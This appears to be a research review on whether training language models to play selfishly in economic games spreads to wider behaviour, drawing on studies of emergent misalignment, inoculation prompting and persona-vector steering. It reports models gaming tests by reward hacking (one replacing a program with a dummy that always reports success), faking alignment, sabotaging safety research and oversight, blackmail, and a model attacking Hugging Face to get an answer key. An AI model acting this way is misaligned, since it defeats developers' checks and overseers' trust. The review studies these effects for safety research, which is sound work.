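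In economic games, reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated much less in a public goods game after reasoning step by step. Reasoning might therefore hide the effects of selfish training in one test and exaggerate them in another, so researchers should test with and without it. Lu and colleagues limited their selfish copy of GPT-4o to 20 characters per answer, so we don't know how it would have played if it could reason first.

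#### Differences between models

The gap between Llama and Qwen is not unusual. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of data, nearly all with a matched control that gave good answers to the same prompts. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training. To compare behaviours that were common beforehand with ones that were rare, they used

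shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of answers before training and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The matched controls barely changed. Ministral also became worse at ordinary tasks, which may explain part of its shift. Qwen may have barely shifted because the fine-tuning method left parts of its unusual architecture untouched.

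An average can also hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.08 on average, but by 0.43 in deception. Domingues and colleagues didn't measure selfishness, so their results can't show which models selfish training would affect most. They do show that a result from one model, whether positive or negative, is weak evidence about other models.

### Training to win an audience

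Rewarding a model for winning can make it more dishonest even when nobody shows it a dishonest answer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to win customers, votes or attention on social media. A model wrote competing messages about a product, a candidate or a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who each chose the message they preferred, and the model learned to imitate the winner. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training, for the version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

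| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. That is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large to be chance. Most of the other rises are much smaller, such as Qwen's misleading sales pitches going from about 9 to 13. The next clearest change in the table is a fall in Llama's social media disinformation, from about 80 posts to 57. Nine of the ten rates rose, so the general direction probably isn't due to chance, but the size of the effect on any one task is uncertain.

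The study also isn't evidence of spread, because El and Zou looked for dishonesty only in new messages of the kind the model had trained to write, where exaggeration may help to win. They didn't test whether a model that had learned to sell electronics became less honest about anything else. They also had no control model trained on messages chosen for accuracy or at random, so fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the change. The Werewolves experiment by He and colleagues is a better test of spread because it measured deception in dialogues outside the games.

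### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A model asked to write a program might make the program stop before the tests run, so no test can fail. Like defection, this earns the model a higher reward but leaves someone else worse off, in this case the developer, who wanted a working program.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told models about possible ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either documents written for the purpose or hints in the prompt. They then trained the models on those tasks, which came from the company's own training. The models that learned to cheat became misaligned on six tests unrelated to the training tasks. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

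*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) reports a very different result for two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. The models found the cheats by trial and error, without being told about them, during reinforcement learning on a wide variety of coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one case, it replaced a basic program on the computer with a dummy that always reported success.

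The cheating spread to new tasks, including a chess environment and some outside coding problems, but the models often gave up after one attempt. Both models scored about the same on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests as they had before training, and close to zero on nearly all of them.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Hints in the prompt described the cheats. The model became broadly misaligned, and in some evaluations it was more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

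| | Tasks | How the model learned about cheats | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Documents or hints | Strong |
| Jose and Stastny | 103 problems with wrong tests | Hints | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Many different coding tasks | Trial and error | Almost none |

Special documents aren't necessary, since hints alone were enough in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents or hints may lead a model to represent reward hacking as a single trait, which it already associates with bad characters. A model that finds many separate tricks might instead learn a set of techniques. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because both of the models they used became broadly misaligned after training to imitate insecure code.

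One result from Yudelson and Ivanov counts against a simpler explanation, that bad behaviour spreads whenever a model classifies it as wrong. They added a prompt that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The model soon went back to cheating, but its scores on the misalignment tests didn't change.

Reinforcement learning can also have effects that standard tests miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools and more inclined to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less so. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model called Hacker-Opus to cheat and then placed it in simulations of recent cybersecurity incidents, where it attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get an answer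 key. The version without this training never did so. But it was very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

Training on self-interest could have equally specific effects. A model might pass a questionnaire about its character and still take advantage of a trading partner whenever that would raise its score. A test of whether selfishness spreads should therefore include realistic tasks that reward selfish behaviour, as well as questions about the model's values.

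### Telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable

The educational control suggests that developers could limit how far bad behaviour spreads by telling the model during training that someone wants it. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

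This may be why Lu and colleagues' selfish copy didn't act like a selfish buyer in the car questions. Its training examples included an instruction to maximise expected payoff, which works much like an inoculation prompt. Training on the same answers without that instruction might have changed the copy's responses to the car questions more.

Inoculation doesn't always work. A replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit. Anthropic reports that it is hard to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

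The prompt can also become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that told it to. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Learning from its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so inoculation may be safer there, though not completely safe.

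The reassurance also seems to work better when it accompanies the behaviour than when it appears elsewhere in the training data. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, then trained them to cheat without an inoculation prompt. The models' answers were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

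If the same is true of economics material, a chapter explaining that self-interest is only a modelling assumption may do little to stop selfishness learned in training from spreading to other situations. Stating the assumption in each exercise would probably work better. However, the documents about reward hacking had to overcome an association the model already had, and a model may associate textbook self-interest with bad behaviour less strongly.

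### Mixing in ordinary data

Companies rarely train a model on only one narrow subject. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code.

But the model had partly learned from the ordinary conversations when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer inside a piece of Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the training mixture, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

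Further training on ordinary helpful conversations worked better. After 10,000 of them, the version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time without the Python instruction and 0.4% with it.

Mixing could have the same effect on selfish play. A model trained on selfish answers to payoff tables and considerate answers to everything else could learn to be selfish whenever it sees a payoff table. Testing the model in everyday language would miss this, while testing it only on games would find it but might wrongly suggest that the model had become selfish in general.

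### Good behaviour can spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

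They then restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating in other fields. On impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

A further control shows that the reward mattered, rather than the subject of the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the conversations from all fields, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved on seven. Piche and colleagues' study of selfish play had a similar control, but tested only its behaviour in games.

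Beneficial training may also protect a model against later harmful training. When a model with beneficial training was then fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that this comparison can't separate the effect of the beneficial reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

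These results make it more plausible that rewarding cooperation in games could make a model more considerate elsewhere, but the training was very different. In the training conversations, the model had to handle competing interests and uncertain facts in many realistic situations. Choosing "cooperate" in a payoff table requires much less judgement, so a model may learn less from it.

### Which conditions selfish play meets

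These experiments suggest several conditions that make narrow training more likely to change behaviour elsewhere. Training on a labelled game, meaning one whose prompt presents it as a game and lists the rules and payoffs, meets only some of them.

| Condition | Selfish play in a labelled game |
|---|---|
| The model harms someone who trusted it, and nobody asked it to | Usually not met, because the rules allow defection and the prompt may ask for the highest score |
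| The new situation resembles the training | Met by other games with points, but not by most conversations |
| The narrow training contains little ordinary data | Met in most experiments, but not when textbooks are a small part of a developer's data |
| The model already associates the behaviour with bad character | Unclear, since people describe defection both as rational and as a betrayal |
| The model is easily changed by fine-tuning | Varies widely between models |

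Given these conditions, selfish play should spread easily to similar games and much less to everyday behaviour. Lu and colleagues' results fit this prediction fairly well. Jiao and colleagues' results fit it less well, because their model also changed on a narcissism questionnaire, which has no points to win. But their model had practised defecting against a cooperative opponent, which is closer to harming someone who trusted it than writing "defect" in an exam answer is.

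The details of a game can therefore matter more than its name. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, the rules didn't forbid lying, but a Qwen model gained by deceiving a partner that trusted it. This resembles the insecure code more than any other selfish play researchers have trained so far. Nobody has yet tested whether that model also became less honest outside the game.

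## What changes inside a model when it acts selfishly

A model that gives less weight to other people may make the same choices as one that treats every payoff table as an exam question. Researchers can look for a difference between them in the numbers each model computes while producing its answer.

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (usually a word or part of a word). Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 48 layers, and each produces 5,120 numbers per token. The activations depend on the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

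To find activations connected with selfishness, researchers collect examples that differ mainly in that respect and average the activations on each side. The difference between the two averages is a direction. Suppose the list held only two numbers, which averaged (4, 1) when the model acted generously and (2, 5) when it acted selfishly. The direction from selfish to generous would be (2, −4). Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction while it answers an ordinary prompt:

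steered activations = original activations + *α* × direction

If the original activations are (3, 3), setting *α* to 0.5 gives (4, 1), the generous average, and setting it to −0.5 gives (2, 5), the selfish average. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the steering stops. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such a difference between averages a persona vector when it corresponds to a character trait.

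Steering is necessary because a difference in activations may not affect the model's choice. If only one of two prompts contains the word "selfish", the activations will differ because the words do. Steering under a neutral prompt tests whether the direction affects what the model does.

### A direction that changes giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide $100 in a dictator game. Two prompts differed only in whether they described the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish and 46.4% when described as neither. The neutral figure is close to the generous one, so most of the difference between the two prompts comes from the word "selfish".

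Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of more than 8 million. Features are often easier to interpret than raw activations. The researchers picked 2,048 features that differed strongly between the two prompts, even when they changed the sum of money or replaced "selfish" with "egoistic".

To test whether these features affected giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of 328 features that are also active during multi-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 randomly chosen from the less distinctive features.

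Zhang and colleagues combined 655 of the features into one direction. Steering the model with it also changed the model's choices in games they hadn't used to find it. As the trustor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when they added the direction and 2.8% when they subtracted it. Ultimatum offers and contributions to a public good moved the same way. As a placebo, they steered the model while it answered three arithmetic-style puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and ball. Its answers hardly changed, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

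This placebo is weaker than it looks. In every game, adding the direction raised the number in the model's answer. It even raised the smallest offer the responder would accept in the ultimatum game, although a more altruistic responder should, if anything, accept less. The direction may have more to do with equal division than with concern for others, or it may partly push the model from answers like 0 towards answers like 50. Some of the features make "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and others make "split" and "50" more likely. A puzzle with one right answer leaves little room for such a push. A harder test would ask the model how much it wants to keep, so that generosity requires a smaller number.

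Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided part of this problem by finding a direction outside games. They had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers, with instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. Adding the resulting direction raised the average amount the model gave away in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. This is better evidence that a model uses some of the same internal processes for everyday dilemmas and for games with money.

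Subtracting the direction had weaker and less consistent effects, and subtracting a lot of it increased some offers. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. The low starting gift of $15 could explain part of the weaker effect, though the amount that Zhang and colleagues' model gave in the trust game fell from a similar level to almost nothing. If selfishness has its own direction, a researcher who measured only the altruistic one could miss the effect of selfish training.

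Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for how generous the model expects others to be, so researchers may be able to distinguish a change in a model's values from a change in its beliefs. When they subtracted the altruism direction, the model wrote more like an economics textbook. In the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering. Textbook language and low giving therefore go together in this model, but the steering result doesn't establish that training the model on textbook language would make it give less.

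#### Whether selfish training would use the direction

Because one direction affects several games, selfishness learned in one game could spread to others. If training on defection moved a model's activations along that direction, its dictator-game gifts and trust would probably fall too. But training could also teach a model to answer "defect" in a prisoner's dilemma without moving its activations along this direction. Zhang and colleagues, like Sun and Zhang, changed activations by hand rather than training a model on selfish play. Their results show what would happen if training changed activations in the same way.

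To find out whether selfish training shifts a model's activations towards selfishness, a researcher could measure them before and after the training, and in a matched control. If they had shifted, the researcher could reverse the shift and see whether the model's gifts recovered. Measuring the shift alone isn't enough, because the features that change most may not be the ones that most affect behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers tried to prevent broad misalignment by blocking 20 features. Blocking the 20 that had changed most during harmful training worked only partly, and much less well than blocking 20 chosen by testing each feature's effect on behaviour.

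### Cooperation that depends on the names of the moves

Some of the cooperation that selfish training might remove is a response to particular words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, naming each move without reasoning first. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated as the researchers disguised the game.

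| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, moves called Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when one of the moves was called Cooperate. When the moves were called Circle and Square instead, they cooperated roughly half as often or less. In six other social dilemmas with randomly generated payoffs and the same neutral labels, they cooperated even less, between 0% and 39% of the time. These disguised versions had only three to five runs each and the results varied widely, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop in cooperation is clear.

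The smallest model changed in the opposite direction. It nearly always defected when the game was named and cooperated much more without the name. Its apparent selfishness probably came from recognising a famous game and its well-known answer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also converted the smallest model's activations after each layer into probabilities for the two moves, as if that layer were the last. For about three quarters of the layers, "Defect" was more likely. The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 95% before the final layer cut it to 39%. The late climb, which they call a cooperative override, disappeared when the moves were called Circle and Square.

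They could also control the choice through a single direction. Depending on the value they fixed it to at one layer, the probability of cooperating ranged from 0% to 92.5%. But when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction, and fixing its value in the same way had little effect. The original direction does influence the choice, but the method for finding it isn't dependable.

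The paper's claim that the final layer's correction tracks which models cooperate when reasoning step by step doesn't fit its own results. The 70-billion-weight Llama model ended with an 82% probability of cooperating, the highest of the three models examined, yet it defected almost every time it reasoned before choosing.

The renaming test matters for any study of selfish training. Suppose a model always cooperates in the named game, but only half the time when the actions are called Circle and Square. Training on answers that say "Defect" might cut the first rate to zero by removing the model's response to the word "Cooperate", and leave the second rate unchanged. A researcher who tested only the named game would mistake this for a general collapse in cooperation. One set of neutral labels isn't enough either, because the surrounding text also affects cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific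 Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that models' cooperation changed significantly when only the framing of the instructions changed, for example to moral language.

### Three explanations for broad change

If selfish training does change behaviour well beyond games, something must connect the two. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training on insecure code or bad advice causes misalignment elsewhere, but Domingues and colleagues say the question is still contested. The evidence so far comes from training on harmful data, not from selfish play.

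#### The model takes on a character

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model first learns to predict text by people and fictional characters of every kind, and later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. On this account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like whoever would plausibly give that answer. This would explain why training on insecure code changes a model's behavior much more broadly when nobody asked for the flaws than when the user requested them. Marks and colleagues compare the first case to praising a child for bullying, and the second to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

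*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides some of the main evidence. OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice and found one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the misalignment score rose above zero.

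*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models, and adding a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. If economics material works similarly, exercises with sample answers would be more likely to spread selfishness than textbook chapters.

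*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest test of cause and effect. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B's activations by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout training cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions Nadaf found to the model without any harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

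However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that this model needed the directions to learn that behaviour at all, but not that they caused it to spread to other subjects.

How far a character's behaviour spreads may depend on how close that character is to the usual assistant. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to adopt particular behaviours under a role such as "Competitor". In some cases, they first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text in the role as it would outside it. With this extra step, the behaviour spread further beyond the role in all nine conditions. For reward hacking under the Competitor role, a measure of how confined the behaviour was to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A model that learns to defect as a ruthless trader might therefore be less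 selfish outside that role than a model that learns to defect in its ordinary voice.

Persona vectors could also help predict the effects of selfish training. Marks and colleagues describe work by Runjin Chen and others, who found such vectors for traits including "evil" and sycophancy. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), how far a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it later showed, and the researchers proposed checking data against the vectors before training. A developer could check game theory exercises against an altruism direction in the same way. The vectors can also reveal unexpected effects, such as an increase in "evil" after training on mathematics with invalid solutions.

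#### The broad lesson is easier to learn

Many changes to a model's weights would make it give bad financial advice. Some would affect only financial advice, while others would make all its advice bad. If the training data contains only financial questions, both kinds of change can get the same score, and training will produce whichever is easier to reach. The narrower change may be harder to reach because the model has to learn when to give bad advice as well as how.

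*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) summarises evidence for this from Soligo and co-authors (2026). They found that a model can learn a narrow solution, but only with an added penalty for departing from the original model's answers. The broad solution fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model than the narrow one, and was more stable when they disturbed the weights slightly.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using such a penalty. They varied how quickly Qwen2.5-32B learned from risky financial advice during training, but no schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with Soligo and co-authors' result, though the study covers only one model, one dataset and one search method.

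This explanation is compatible with the one about characters. A model that can already imitate a malicious person may need only a small change to do so by default, which would make that character the easy solution.

The easier lesson to learn is much less obvious when the training data consists of defections. "Take whatever gives you the most" is short and applies almost everywhere. But a model already trained on many textbooks could also easily learn a narrow rule, to give the textbook answer whenever a prompt looks like a textbook game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's smallest model already seemed to follow something like this narrow rule.

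#### The effect depends on similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before harmful training, they recorded a model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 varied questions from real users. They measured how far each question lay from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

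The distance between two sets of activations is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. After training, the models gave the most misaligned answers to the questions closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, where −1 would mean that misalignment always fell as distance grew. Before training, the correlation was close to zero.

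The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Presenting the same material as code to complete, rather than as requests for advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal changes also differed between sets of data. When Li and colleagues removed the misalignment direction of a model trained on bad medical advice from that same model, its misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single "evil" direction causes misalignment in every case.

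The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question. Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the three sets of bad advice, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to answer badly. Adding a few random characters or words to a question could also change its misalignment score drastically, in ways distance did not predict.

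Their case against the persona explanation is also weaker than they suggest. When they told models to act evil, they found almost no average correlation between misalignment and distance, unlike in the trained models. But that average combines correlations of −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, and the pattern in Olmo was much the same as the one training produced. A trained persona could also appear more strongly in situations like the ones it was trained in, so a decline in misalignment with distance doesn't rule out the persona explanation.

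### What each explanation predicts for a model trained to defect

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes on a character | Selfishness appears in conversation as well as games, mainly if the defections suggest a selfish person | The effect is the same whether the defections betray a partner or simply follow a request |
| The broad lesson is easier | Selfishness spreads unless training penalises changes elsewhere | The model learns to defect only in the training game without any penalty |
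| The effect depends on similarity | Behaviour changes most in other payoff tables, less in bargaining described in words, and least in everyday conversation | Distant situations change as much as close ones |

The existing results on selfish training don't clearly favour one row. Li and colleagues' account fits Lu and colleagues' selfish copy of GPT-4o better than it fits the higher narcissism scores that Jiao and colleagues found. But a questionnaire that seems distant to a person can still produce similar activations in a model, so a fair test has to measure the distance between activations.

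Training several copies of one model could help tell the explanations apart. Two copies would learn to defect in the same way on the same payoff tables, but the first would be betraying a partner who had promised to cooperate, while the second would be obeying a user who wanted the highest score. If the first copy became much more selfish than the second in everyday conversation, and both sets of prompts were about equally similar to the test questions, that would favour the persona explanation.

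Two more copies of the model would learn the same selfish choices, one from payoff tables and the other from stories about flatmates or colleagues. If the effect of training depends on similarity, each copy should change mainly in tests that resemble its own training. Both copies should act more selfishly in both kinds of test if training has given them a selfish character.

A researcher could test whether the broad lesson is easier to learn by training another copy on the payoff tables with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions. If this copy learned to defect just as reliably but needed a larger change to its weights, the narrow lesson would be possible to learn but harder. If it needed no larger change, ease of learning would be a poor explanation for any selfishness that spread beyond the payoff tables in the copies trained without the penalty.

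Researchers could also hold the altruism direction at its original value during training. If the model still learned to defect but its gifts in the dictator game no longer fell, that direction would be a likely route for the spread of selfishness. The model must still learn to defect for this test to work, because Nadaf's intervention prevented the spread by preventing that learning.

All the copies would need answers of similar length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that differences in response length explained much of the apparent recovery. Selfish answers in a game can be as short as one word, while considerate advice often takes several paragraphs, so an experiment on selfish training could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of selfishness.
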